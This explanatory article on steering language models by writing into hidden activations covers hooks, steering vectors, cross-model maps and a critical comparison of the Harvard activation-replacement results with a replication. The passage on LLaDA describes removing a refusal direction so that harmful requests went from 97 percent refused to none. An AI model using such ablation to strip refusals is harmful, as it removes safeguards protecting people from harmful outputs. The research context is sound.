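# Can one language model steer another by writing into its hidden activations?

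## Hidden activations, hooks and the ways to write into a running model

A large language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, by computing how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. When people connect two such models, usually one generates text and the other receives it as part of its prompt. Some researchers now take a vector (a list of numbers) from inside one model, or compute one from the model's internal numbers, and write it into a second model while the second model is running. If the second model's output changes as intended, the first has steered it.

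*Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen methods of this general kind, calls the practice latent communication. When models communicate by text, one has to generate the message token by token and the other has to process it, and a short message may leave out doubts and alternatives that were still present in the first model's activations. Sending a vector avoids generating and processing text, but people cannot read the vector, and it depends on how the two models are built.

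### From tokens to hidden states

The model begins by looking up an embedding for each token, a vector whose values it learned in training. GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters that served in much of the early steering work, has vectors of 1,600 numbers. That count is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2-XL. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token's vector separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write a layer as two additions, which in simpler notation are:

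u = h + Attention(norm(h))

h_next = u + FeedForward(norm(u))

Here h is a token's vector as it enters the layer, and norm rescales a vector to a standard size before the layer uses it. This rescaling explains much of what happens when someone steers too hard. The vector that leaves the layer, h_next, is the token's hidden state at that layer. Liu uses "activation" more broadly, for any intermediate output inside the model, but in work on steering "activation" and "hidden state" usually mean the same thing.

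Each layer adds its output to a token's vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers. Every layer reads from the stream, and what one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. Steering relies on this, because a vector that an experimenter adds halfway through the model reaches the later layers in the same way as a layer's own output.

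Elhage and colleagues also point out that the coordinates of the stream are arbitrary. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect two separately trained models to share an orientation. This is one reason an activation from one model usually needs a map, a function that converts it, before it goes into the other.

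After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into one score per vocabulary token, converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Every attention layer computes a key and a value for each token. The key helps determine how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the value is the information they draw from it. The model stores the keys and values of all tokens so far in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. A change to a prompt token's hidden state can therefore keep affecting the output, because the layers above compute that token's keys and values from the changed state, and attention uses them for every later token.

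### Hooks, senders and receivers

The tool for changing a hidden state is a hook, a small function that a programmer attaches to a layer. In PyTorch, a common software library for running such models, the hook runs each time a component has computed its output, and any value the hook returns replaces that output, as the reference page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* sets out. In outline:

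```
define hook(layer, input, output):
    changed = output + alpha * v
    return changed

handle = attach hook to layer 6
generate text from the prompt
handle.remove()
```

The last line matters because a hook left in place keeps altering every later run. The beginner's guide *Implementing activation steering* has fuller versions of this code for several libraries. A hook can also just read the output, by saving a copy and returning nothing.

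When two models are involved, the sender supplies the activations and the receiver is the model that the hook alters. The receiver's weights can stay frozen, meaning that it isn't retrained, and it behaves as it did before once the hook is removed.

### Add, blend or replace

Let h be the receiver's hidden state for one token at one layer, v the incoming vector, and α (alpha) a number that sets the strength. Writing v into the receiver is called injection, and it has three common forms. To show the arithmetic, let h = (2, 0, −1), v = (0, 4, 1) and α = 0.5, although real vectors have thousands of entries.

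| Form | Formula | Working | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | h + αv | (2, 0, −1) + (0, 2, 0.5) | (2, 2, −0.5) |
| Blend | (1 − α)h + αv | (1, 0, −0.5) + (0, 2, 0.5) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Replace | h becomes v | – | (0, 4, 1) |

Adding a vector to the old state h keeps all of h. Blending, which equals h + α(v − h), moves the state a fraction α of the way toward v and removes that fraction of h. At α = 0 the state is unchanged, and at α = 1 blending becomes replacement, which discards everything the receiver had computed for that token at that layer.

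Adding, blending and replacing have all been used between models. Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, pause the receiver at a middle layer, combine its state for the last token with the sender's, and let it continue. Their "sum" is adding with α = 1, their "mean" is blending with α = ½, and their third option is plain replacement. They suspect that summing does worse because it produces a vector about twice as long as a normal activation, which the receiver's later layers have not encountered. They argue that replacement at the last token does less harm than one might expect, since the states of the earlier tokens probably hold most of what the receiver needs. But this does not hold for every pair of models. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026), replacement did heavy damage, while weak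 adding had little effect on the receiver. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) applies the blend formula to key-value caches, with one number setting the sender's share in every layer.

An experimenter also has to choose which token positions to change. Ramesh and Li change only the last token, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues copy one vector onto every token of the prompt.

### Steering inside a single model

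Adding vectors became a popular way to steer a single model before people tried it much between two models. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced a version called activation addition in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They ran GPT-2-XL on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the hidden states at a chosen layer, and subtracted the "Hate" states from the "Love" states. The difference, multiplied by a strength, was the steering vector. They then gave the model a new prompt, "I hate you because", and added the vector to its hidden states as it ran. The model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" without the vector and "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" with it.

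Turner and colleagues chose their showcase completions from the first three the model produced, so the wording of these examples is weaker evidence than their counts. With a "weddings" vector at the best layer, more than 90 percent of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 percent without the vector.

The vector was compared with simply putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. On sentences about weddings, the two methods had nearly the same effect: the vector cut perplexity to 0.875 of its normal value, and the added word cut it to 0.890. On unrelated sentences, the vector left perplexity almost unchanged, at 0.994, while the added word raised it to 1.132. The vector therefore affected predictions on unrelated text less, although a single added word is a weak substitute for a well-written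 prompt.

A vector from one pair of words also carries whatever else happens to distinguish those two words. The usual remedy is the mean difference:

v = (average of h over texts with the concept) − (average of h over texts without it)

According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, Rimsky and colleagues moved from single pairs to averages in 2024. Taimeskhanov and colleagues themselves use 500 generated texts with the concept and 500 without it. The texts without the concept can express its opposite or be whatever the model generates from an empty prompt.

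### When the strength is too high

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove in their theoretical model that as α grows, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones, so there is a useful range of α where the concept is prominent and the text is still varied, and beyond it a few tokens hold most of the probability.

When α is very large, the model's output no longer depends on the prompt. Each later layer makes two additions to the stream, and it normalises its input before computing each one, so the additions stay bounded however large α becomes. The injected vector αv has no such bound, and eventually it becomes much larger than both the original state and everything the later layers add. The model normalises the sum once more before it computes its scores, which removes the sum's length and leaves little except the direction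 of v. This prediction held up in tests on eleven models. At α = 200, a "joy" vector put words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the most likely next tokens.

The text gets worse well before that point. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) attributes the lower fluency and repetition to hidden states that drift, in length or direction, away from those the model normally produces. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tried strengths from 1 to 20 on a range of personas. The intended trait usually peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while automated scores for coherence and relevance fell toward zero. A minority of traits, mostly those involving format and style, benefited from stronger steering.

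*Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) tested a vector for concise answers at a range of strengths. As the strength rose from 0.1 to 1.5, the mean answer length fell from 209 characters to 42. Above a strength of about 1.0, the answers broke into fragments or came out empty. Internal measures of how well the hidden states matched the concise style kept improving all the same, so a good match inside the model does not guarantee good output.

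Even moderate steering degrades a model's output. When Turner and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone, the success rate rose from 41.7 to 66.9 percent, but a disfluency score also rose, from 6.1 to 15.2. Taimeskhanov and colleagues find that when the steering strength α is near zero, the average damage to prediction grows with the square of α, so halving a small strength should cut the damage to about a quarter. That may be why the wedding vector, at a strength of 1, did no visible harm to unrelated text.

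Values of the strength α do not transfer between experiments, because the vectors it multiplies and the states they are added to differ in length. Turner and colleagues typically used strengths below 15, while the concise vector stopped working above 1. A partial remedy is to shrink the new state back to the length of the old one, as *A Coin Flip Per Token* does. In the toy example, adding the vector lengthened the state from 2.24 to 2.87, and multiplying the result by 0.78 would restore the original length.

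### Three meanings of "one model steers another"

In the weakest sense, one model steers another by passing on a fixed direction. Someone computes a steering vector once in the sender, for example for cheerfulness or refusal, converts it if necessary, and adds it to the receiver whatever the prompt. The sender doesn't need to be running when the vector is added. This method passes on only a general setting, such as a tone or a topic, and a single vector is limited in what it can set. Turner and colleagues tried to build one from a sentence about following the word "goose" with a special phrase, but the steered GPT-2-XL did not follow the rule and its text became gibberish.

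A sender can also pass on the state it has computed from one particular input. In a game that Ramesh and Li devised, the sender gets a sentence that places a person at a landmark, and the receiver has to name the country the person is in. Because the answer changes from round to round, no fixed vector can supply it. According to Liu, one token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the raw numbers in one hidden state carry more than 40,000. This comparison overstates the vector's advantage, since a text message can have many tokens and the receiver may not be able to use all 40,000 bits. Even if the receiver scores better with the sender's activations, it may not be using their content, because any vector inserted in that place might raise the score. To check for this, a careful experiment also sends the receiver the activations for a different question.

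The most ambitious meaning is a live loop, in which one model reads the other's state, decides what to change, and writes:

```
for each new token:
    h = receiver's hidden state at layer 12
    v, alpha = steering_model(h, goal)
    receiver's hidden state at layer 12 = h + alpha * v
```

A large model could use a hook to read a smaller model's activations and change them to steer it toward a desired output. Connecting the two models is easy, because the hook function that changes a layer's output also receives that output. Steering is harder, because the large model has to interpret activations from another network and then produce values that will have the right effect there.

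To read activations, researchers train activation oracles, which are language models that receive injected activations and describe them in words. The form of injection therefore matters for reading as well as for steering. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that adding a length-matched vector after the second layer worked better on Qwen3-8B than replacing a token's embedding, but it gives no formal comparison. If an oracle only describes activations, something else must decide what to write into the model and then write it.

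All three kinds of steering need access to the receiver's internals. Turner and colleagues note that their method does not work through a typical API (a service that takes in text and returns text), because the model has to expose its activations at the chosen layer. Liu points out that methods that feed a sender's hidden states into a receiver need such access to both models. This access became routine only when developers released the weights of model families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. With a closed model, only the company that runs it could build any of these systems.

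## Why activations do not fit another model, and the maps used to convert them

Copying an activation from one model into another usually produces nothing useful, even with full access to both models. The models can differ in width, the orientation of their coordinates, the typical length of their vectors, depth, and how they split text into tokens. Models fine-tuned from the same original, meaning that developers trained it further, avoid most of these differences.

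### Reusing a vector without a map

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested whether related models can share steering vectors. They trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems and keeping the model's weights fixed. They then added the vectors trained in one model to another model in the same group, without conversion. Two groups each contained a Qwen2.5 base model and its instruction-tuned and mathematics versions, one group at 1.5 billion parameters and the other at 7 billion. A third group contained Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version.

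Their measure compares the borrowed vectors with the ones trained in the receiver itself:

normalised gain = (score with borrowed vectors − score with none) / (score with own vectors − score with none)

A gain of 1 means that the borrowed vectors work as well as the receiver's own. The gain was positive for 13 of the 14 ordered pairs, but it ranged from 0.05 to 0.94. These are some of the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

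| Sender → receiver | No vectors | Borrowed | Own | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B → its Instruct version | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B → Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 30.0 | 36.4 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B → Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 34.8 | 38.9 | −0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → its Instruct version | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 0.74 |
| The same Llama pair, other chat template | 11.8 | 11.7 | 26.1 | −0.01 |

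The −0.34 represents a loss of only one point, because the receiver's own vectors would have gained it only three. The last two rows are more troubling, because changing the receiver's chat template, the fixed wording around a user's question, eliminated the whole gain. Some of what related models share may also be quite shallow. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained for the last layer alone mainly made the model begin its answer with "To", and appending "To" to the prompt gave about three quarters of that vector's improvement.

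Equal width is not enough when the models have no common ancestor. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, worked with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which starts from a row of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps. They computed a mean difference between harmful and harmless requests, scaled it to length 1, and removed that direction v from every hidden state:

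h_new = h − (h · v)v

In LLaDA, the vector cut the share of harmful requests that drew a standard refusal phrase from 97 percent to 0. Although it came from English prompts, it also cut refusals of Chinese requests from 97 percent to 1. When the team applied it unchanged to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which writes from left to right, it produced "no measurable change" in refusals or in the safety rating of the answers.

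Shnaidman and colleagues' test can't establish their conclusion that the direction is specific to diffusion models. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models of this size, are almost at right angles, with a cosine typically about 1/64. If the two models' coordinates are unrelated, removing LLaDA's direction therefore removes almost none of Llama's, even if both models represent refusal in the same way. Testing whether they do would require first converting LLaDA's direction into Llama's coordinates.

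### Five differences between models

The most obvious obstacle is that the two models' activations may differ in width, and two vectors can be added or blended only if they have the same number of entries. Liu gives the example of a Llama model with 4,096 entries and a Qwen model with 5,120. As a shortcut, Ramesh and Li drop the surplus entries (truncation).

Elhage and colleagues point out that a model's coordinate axes are arbitrary, so two models' axes may not correspond even if the models have the same width. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for cheerfulness in one model and for formality in another, where cheerfulness is (0, 1). Copying the first model's cheerfulness vector into the second would then make the second model formal.

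The typical length of vectors also differs, even between two places in one model. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the final hidden states of Qwen3-4B are on average about 140 times as long as its input embeddings. A vector of ordinary length in one place can therefore overwhelm everything else in another.

Steering another model also requires choosing which layer to read from and which to write to. Liu finds three common schemes: from the sender's last layer to the receiver's first, from every layer to the layer with the same number, and between a few selected layers. Matching by number makes little sense if one model has 32 layers and the other 42. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares layers without a map by listing, for a given text, the other texts whose activations are closest to it in each model.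 The lists from layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B were much alike, as were those from Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40. The later pair is about 95 percent of the way through both models, but the earlier pair is 31 percent of the way through Llama and 48 percent through Gemma, so relative depth is only a rough guide to which layers match.

The choice of layer matters because a vector suited to one layer may be wrong for another. Sinii and colleagues added a vector early in a model and found that the change it caused in later layers was nearly at right angles to the vectors they had trained for those layers. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) avoids matching each layer to a single layer in another model. Its method uses a refusal vector from a second model. It maps the final prompt token's activation at each layer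 into the second model's space, applies the vector there, and maps the resulting change back.

The last obstacle is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *XBRIDGE* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the vocabularies of three model families. Llama-3.1 shares 85 percent of its tokens with Qwen2.5, while Mistral-7B shares only 32 percent. Frequent tokens are more likely to match, so in a sample of questions and documents, 97 percent of Llama's tokens and 88 percent of Mistral's had an exact Qwen counterpart. But "199" is one token in Llama and three in Qwen, and "Angeles" is one in Mistral and three in Qwen. After the first such mismatch, the same position in the two models no longer holds the same piece of text. One solution is to use only the final token of a prompt, where both models have read the whole text. Another is to let the receiver search all of the sender's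 positions, as *XBRIDGE* does.

### Fitting a map

A map can deal with width and orientation together. To fit one, an experimenter runs the same texts through both models and records pairs of activations: x from the sender, with d_A entries, and y from the receiver, with d_B entries. The layers and token positions have to be chosen beforehand. The simplest map is affine, meaning a matrix plus an offset:

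ŷ = Wx + b

W has d_B rows and d_A columns. Least squares picks the W and b that make the sum of the squared errors ‖Wx + b − y‖² as small as possible. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ‖W‖², which keeps the entries of W small. If X and Y hold the paired activations, one pair per row, after subtracting the averages x̄ and ȳ, the solution is:

W = YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, b = ȳ − Wx̄

Without the penalty, it takes at least d_A + 1 pairs to determine the map, which is 4,097 pairs for a sender of width 4,096. If the receiver's width is 5,120, W has about 21 million entries. With fewer than d_A + 1 pairs, many matrices fit the data perfectly, and the penalty selects one with small entries.

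The texts used to fit a map need no labels. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits its ridge maps on neutral text, and *PRISM* (2026), which carries directions from a smaller model to a larger sibling, fits them on harmless inputs only. Someone can therefore fit the map first and use it later to convert a refusal vector. The map turns an activation h into Wh + b and h + v into Wh + Wv + b, so the offset b cancels and the steering vector v becomes Wv. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* rescales Wv to length 1 so that the steering strength means the same in the receiving model. Probes, which detect a concept, need a different conversion rule.

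Orthogonal Procrustes is stricter than ridge regression, since it allows only rotations and reflections. *Rotate2Think* (2026) sets out the standard solution, which Peter Schönemann published in 1966. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along separate axes and another rotation. Procrustes applies it to YᵀX and leaves out the stretch:

YᵀX = UΣVᵀ, Q = UVᵀ, ŷ = Q(x − x̄) + ȳ

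An orthogonal map preserves every distance and angle, so it works well only if the two models arrange their activations in nearly the same shape. It has about half as many free parameters as a general square matrix, so it is less likely to fit noise. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists equal width among the map's requirements, along with a linear relationship and some source of correspondences, such as paired examples or a seed dictionary. The classic version does require equal width, but *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses a rectangular version with the same formula to map a narrower space into a wider one without distorting it.

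A map can also be fitted to pairs of concept vectors instead of activations from running text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) pairs vectors that stand for the same concept in two models, fits a Procrustes map on some concepts and tests it on others. It compares the result with a random direction and with a map fitted to wrongly paired concepts. If the fitted map steers no better than these controls, it has not transferred anything specific to the concept.

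An autoencoder can represent curved relationships. Its encoder compresses an activation into a shorter code, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that code. To convert an activation x from one model to another, an experimenter passes it through the first model's encoder e and then the second model's decoder g, giving ŷ = g(e(x)). Training this encoder and decoder together requires paired activations, usually more than a linear map needs, because the networks must also learn the shape of the relationship.

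*Vision Wormhole* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs paired data only for the last step. Its models accept images as well as text, and each has its own encoder and decoder. During training, the model reads a text, and the encoder and decoder learn to convey it through the image input so that the model reaches the same hidden state and next-token probabilities as it did from the text. Ridge regression on texts that all the models have read then links each model's code to that of one reference model. For ten models, this takes ten encoder–decoder pairs and 18 small linear maps, rather than a separate converter for each of the 90 combinations of sender and receiver. In the paper's tests, teams of models that communicated this way were on average 6.0 percentage points more accurate than teams that exchanged text.

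### How many directions a map can reach

Take a sender of width two and a receiver of width three. Three texts produce these activations:

| Text | Sender x | Receiver y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |

The first text gives the offset, b = (1, 0, 0). Subtracting b from the other two receiver activations gives the columns of W, which are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). A steering vector v = (2, −1) in the sender becomes:

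Wv = 2 · (1, 0, 1) − 1 · (0, 2, 1) = (2, −2, 1)

The vector's length has changed from 2.24 to 3. A Procrustes map would have kept it at 2.24 but would have fit the three texts less well.

Every vector (p, q) becomes (p, 2q, p + q), whose third entry always equals the first plus half the second. All converted vectors therefore lie in one plane, and no choice of p and q produces the direction (0, 0, 1). The same limit holds at any size. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the columns of W, then

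Wv = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v_{d_A}w_{d_A}

Every output of a linear map is a combination of its matrix's d_A columns and lies in the receiver's d_B-dimensional space. The outputs therefore span at most min(d_A, d_B) dimensions. The offset shifts all outputs equally, so it adds no new direction in which they can vary.

A map from a smaller model to a larger one gives only partial control over the larger model's activations. A linear map from a model of width 2,048 to one of width 4,096 can reach at most half of the larger model's dimensions, however much data was used to fit it. If the larger model represents a behavior along a direction outside that half, no vector from the smaller model can produce that direction exactly. A nonlinear map isn't confined to a flat subspace, but it still can't set all the larger model's dimensions independently. For example, a map from (p, q) to (p, q, pq) produces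 points that don't all lie in one plane, but the first two numbers always determine the third.

Mapping from a larger model to a smaller one loses information. A map from width 4,096 to 2,048 must send at least 2,048 independent directions to zero, so two sender states that differ only along those directions become identical after the map. In the toy example, a map from three dimensions back to two could turn (z₁, z₂, z₃) into (z₁, z₂/2). This recovers p and q correctly, but anything the larger model stores along (0, 0, 1) is lost.

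The number of training pairs often limits a map more than the models' widths do. A ridge map fitted on n pairs reaches at most n − 1 directions, because its outputs, apart from the offset, are combinations of the n centred receiver activations in the data. A map fitted on 100 pairs therefore reaches at most 99 directions, however wide the models are. *PRISM* deliberately lowers this limit by reducing each model's activations to the k directions along which they vary most, fitting the ridge map between those, and expanding the result to the receiver's full width. This makes sense if the behavior lies along those directions, but it fails if the behavior depends on a direction along which activations hardly vary on ordinary text.

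### Making converted states usable

A map produces a vector with the right number of entries, but the vector may not resemble anything the receiver normally computes. Yang and colleagues explain that the receiver's later layers learned to process the distribution of hidden states that actually occur at a given layer, which covers a small part of the space, and converted states can fall outside it. Least squares alone creates one such mismatch, because a map that explains 60 percent of the variation in the receiver's activations produces states with only 60 percent of the natural variation, clustered around the average.

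Peng and colleagues respond by adjusting the vectors after the conversion. They studied a team of agents that all run on the same model, so their results concern a mismatch between two places in one model, not between two models. The sender writes a message, and their method takes the final hidden states of its last 64 tokens and converts them into vectors that the receiver can read as input embeddings. It whitens both sets, which evens out how much they vary in different directions, and fits a Procrustes rotation between them. Norm calibration then gives each converted vector s the average length n̄ of the model's token embeddings:

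s_new = s · n̄ / ‖s‖

Finally, the method blends in 30 percent of the nearest token embedding to bring the vector closer to familiar inputs. On five benchmarks with Qwen3-4B, the full method averaged 82.4 percent, compared with 78.9 percent for agents that exchanged text. The average fell to 79.5 percent without norm calibration and to 80.2 percent without blending. Replacing the message with random vectors gave 48.8 percent.

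Replacing the rotation with ridge regression gave 74.9. Peng and colleagues explain this with a proof that ridge outputs are always combinations of the 64 token embeddings used as targets. As the penalty shrinks, the outputs become those embeddings, and the message is just text again. But this comparison is weak evidence about ridge maps in general, because the method fits a new map to each message's 64 states and then applies it to those same states. A map fitted on thousands of other texts can't memorise the targets for a new message. Their claim that the rotation does better because it preserves the geometry of the sender's states is also open to doubt. When there are fewer states than dimensions, complete whitening makes all the centred states equally long and equally far apart, which removes most of that geometry before the rotation is applied.

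Yang and colleagues avoid writing converted states directly and train the receiver to retrieve what it needs. Their sender, Llama-3.1-8B, reads a document, while the receiver, Qwen2.5-7B, sees only a question about it. At four layers a new attention module turns the receiver's own hidden state h into a query, compares it with the sender's last-layer states at every position, and computes a weighted mixture r of what it finds. The receiver's state becomes:

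h_new = h + tanh(a) · r

The learned number a controls how much gets through. The receiver keeps its own state. Training rewards correct answers, which pushes r toward values that the later layers can use. The modules have 264 million parameters, and both language models stay frozen.

Results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, show how much the hidden states contributed. The F1 score measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

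| What the receiver gets besides the question | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.6 |
| The sender's hidden states | 30.3 |
| The document's tokens, converted to Qwen's vocabulary | 56.5 |
| A summary of up to 128 tokens written by the sender | 68.5 |
| The full document as ordinary text | 78.4 |
| Converted tokens and hidden states | 78.8 |

On their own, the hidden states added less than six points. Yang and colleagues attribute this to their losing names and numbers. To test this explanation, they replaced the name that was the answer with an unrelated one in 100 documents. The receiver gave the new name 37 times when only the tokens came from the altered document, and never when only the hidden states did.

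The hidden states add 22 points when combined with the tokens, but on this benchmark the combination barely beats giving Qwen the document as text. Text is also slightly faster, at 0.13 seconds per question against 0.15. Across seven benchmarks, the combination leads plain text by 63.2 to 55.2. That gap may come from training rather than from the sender's states, because the new modules trained on 587 examples from the same seven kinds of task, and the receiver that read plain text had no such training. Giving the trained modules the hidden states of an unrelated document would help show which of the two explains the gap.

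## Replacing one activation with another model's: the Harvard experiments of 2025

Ramesh and Li at Harvard University tried one of the simplest ways to connect two running models, copying a single hidden state from the first into the second. In the abstract of their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, they claim up to a 27 percent improvement over text messages for less than a quarter of the computation. The method passed facts between models in their tests, but a second team that rebuilt one of those tests got scores of almost zero.

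### One hidden state, written once

Model A is the sender and model B is the receiver. Let a be the state of A's last token after layer k, and b the state of B's last token after layer j. The experimenter overwrites b with the sum a + b, the mean (a + b)/2 or a itself, and B continues from there.

In the main experiments, k and j are both 26. Of the two main models, Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32, so only two or six layers remain to turn the new state into B's first word. B can access the copied state for later words only through the keys and values from those last layers.

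If the widths differ, Ramesh and Li line up the two vectors by their last entries and change only the last min(d_A, d_B) entries of B's state. With replacement, a sender state of (7, 8) turns a receiver state of (1, 2, 3) into (1, 7, 8). A wider sender loses its first entries, so (7, 8, 9) turns (1, 2) into (8, 9). When the 3B model (width 3,072) sends to the 8B model (width 4,096), replacement leaves the first 1,024 entries of the 8B model's state unchanged. Each model's axes are arbitrary, so the rule makes the arithmetic possible but doesn't match entries by meaning.

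They optionally convert a with a linear map W first. For this pair, W has 4,096 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 12.6 million numbers. They fitted it by least squares on the final tokens of 3,072 sentences from C4, a large collection of web text. They chose that number because a linear regression needs examples in proportion to its inputs. That many examples are just enough to determine W, with none left over to average out noise.

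### The case for sending a state instead of text

Ramesh and Li argue that text loses both the alternatives a model considered for each token and other facts, which the model's last layers drop because they don't help to predict the next word. They cite studies in which probes read properties of a text poorly from early layers, very well from around the middle onward, and less well near the end. A state from a late enough layer should therefore hold the model's prediction, its confidence and further facts about the prompt. By this argument, though, a layer somewhat past the middle should be a better choice than layer 26, which is close to the end of both models.

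The saving in computation is easier to establish. To send a message of M tokens, A has to generate them and B has to read them. To send a state, A only has to read its prompt up to layer k. Suppose both prompts have P tokens, B answers in T tokens and both models have L layers. Leaving aside the extra cost of attention over long texts, Ramesh and Li's equations come down to these numbers of tokens processed:

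text: M·P + T·(P + M)

activation: (k/L)·P + T·P

With P, M and T all equal to 100 and k/L = 26/28, sending text takes 30,000 and sending the activation takes about 10,100, roughly a third of that. But these equations are for models that reprocess their whole input for every new token. With a key-value cache, which models normally use to avoid this, text takes about (P + M) + (P + M + T) = 500 and the activation about 293, so the saving falls from two thirds to about two fifths.

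### Two games in which only the sender has the fact

For two games, A and B were copies of one model with different prompts. In Countries, the landmark game from the first section, A reads a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens". A never sees B's question, so its state has to contain the country without anyone having asked for it. In Tip Sheets, A reads news about several companies and B has to choose one to invest in. Ramesh and Li generated 100 prompts for Countries and 70 for Tip Sheets, and counted only exact matches with the right answer. These are the percentages correct:

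| What B gets from A | Countries, 3B | Countries, 8B | Tip Sheets, 3B | Tip Sheets, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 2.0 | 38.6 | 54.3 |
| A text message | 69.0 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 85.7 |
| Sum | 34.0 | 71.0 | 50.0 | 85.7 |
| Mean | 36.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 92.9 |
| Replacement | 78.0 | 83.0 | 90.0 | 95.7 |
| One model sees both prompts | 84.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Replacing the activation scored higher than sending text in every column and came within ten points of a single model given all the information. Countries is the better test of whether content reached B, because the correct answer varies by prompt and B almost never names the right country without a message.

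Tip Sheets is weaker evidence because some of the right answers were apparently predictable from B's prompt alone. The sample prompt lists three companies, so guessing should give about 33 percent, but the 8B model scored 54.3 percent with no message.

Replacement's nine-point lead over text messages is less certain than it looks in the paper. The reported 95 percent interval for the 78 percent score runs from 77.7 to 78.2, but the sampling margin for 78 correct answers out of 100 is about eight points on either side. The margin for the lead is about twelve points, assuming the two runs are independent. Ramesh and Li also chose layer 26 by comparing accuracy at many combinations of k and j on these same two games. Text messages had no such setting to tune, which gave replacement an advantage that testing on new prompts would have removed.

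### A second team's results on the same games

Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025), in *KVComm*, rebuilt both games at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology and ran the Harvard method as a baseline for their own. They measured F1, which gives credit for partial matches, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the scores for pairs of identical Llama models:

| What B gets from A | Countries, 3B | Countries, 8B | Tip Sheets, 3B | Tip Sheets, 8B |
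|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| A text exchange | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Replacement | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Keys and values from 70% of A's layers | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| One model sees both prompts | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

On Countries, replacement never scored above 0.01 for any of the nine pairs of models that Shi and colleagues tested, which included Qwen and Falcon models and pairs with different fine-tuning. The more lenient scoring can't explain scores this low. The landmarks may have been harder than Harvard's, since even a model that saw both prompts scored only about 0.6, but the same pairs did nearly as well as that model when they exchanged text.

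On Tip Sheets, the receivers scored 0.01 and 0.05 with no message. Guessing among the three companies would give about 0.33, so they presumably often failed to name one. Replacing the activation raised the scores to 0.37 and 0.36, close to the guessing rate. The injected activation therefore probably made the receivers name a company without conveying which one was right.

Ramesh and Li had assumed that B could do without its last token's state. Shi and colleagues tested how much each position matters in Llama-3.1-8B by setting hidden states to zero, either at one position or at all the others. The last token mattered most, especially in the later layers, where the Harvard method overwrites it. Their own method places A's keys and values beside B's, so that B can attend to them, without overwriting B's hidden states. It recovered nearly everything on Countries, so A's activations did contain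 the country.

The two experiments differ in ways that could matter. Shi and colleagues used instruction-tuned models and their own prompts, 200 for Countries and 500 for Tip Sheets. An example command for the method in their code repository, Zephyroam's *KVComm*, uses the Harvard setting of replacement at layer 26 in both models, but the best layer may depend on the prompts. A method that changes only the last token's activation may also depend heavily on how the prompt ends. Sinii and colleagues' borrowed vectors lost their whole effect in one pair of models when the chat template changed. If something similar happened here, the Harvard scores could be correct and still be of little use for predicting whether the method will work on other prompts.

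### The reasoning benchmarks

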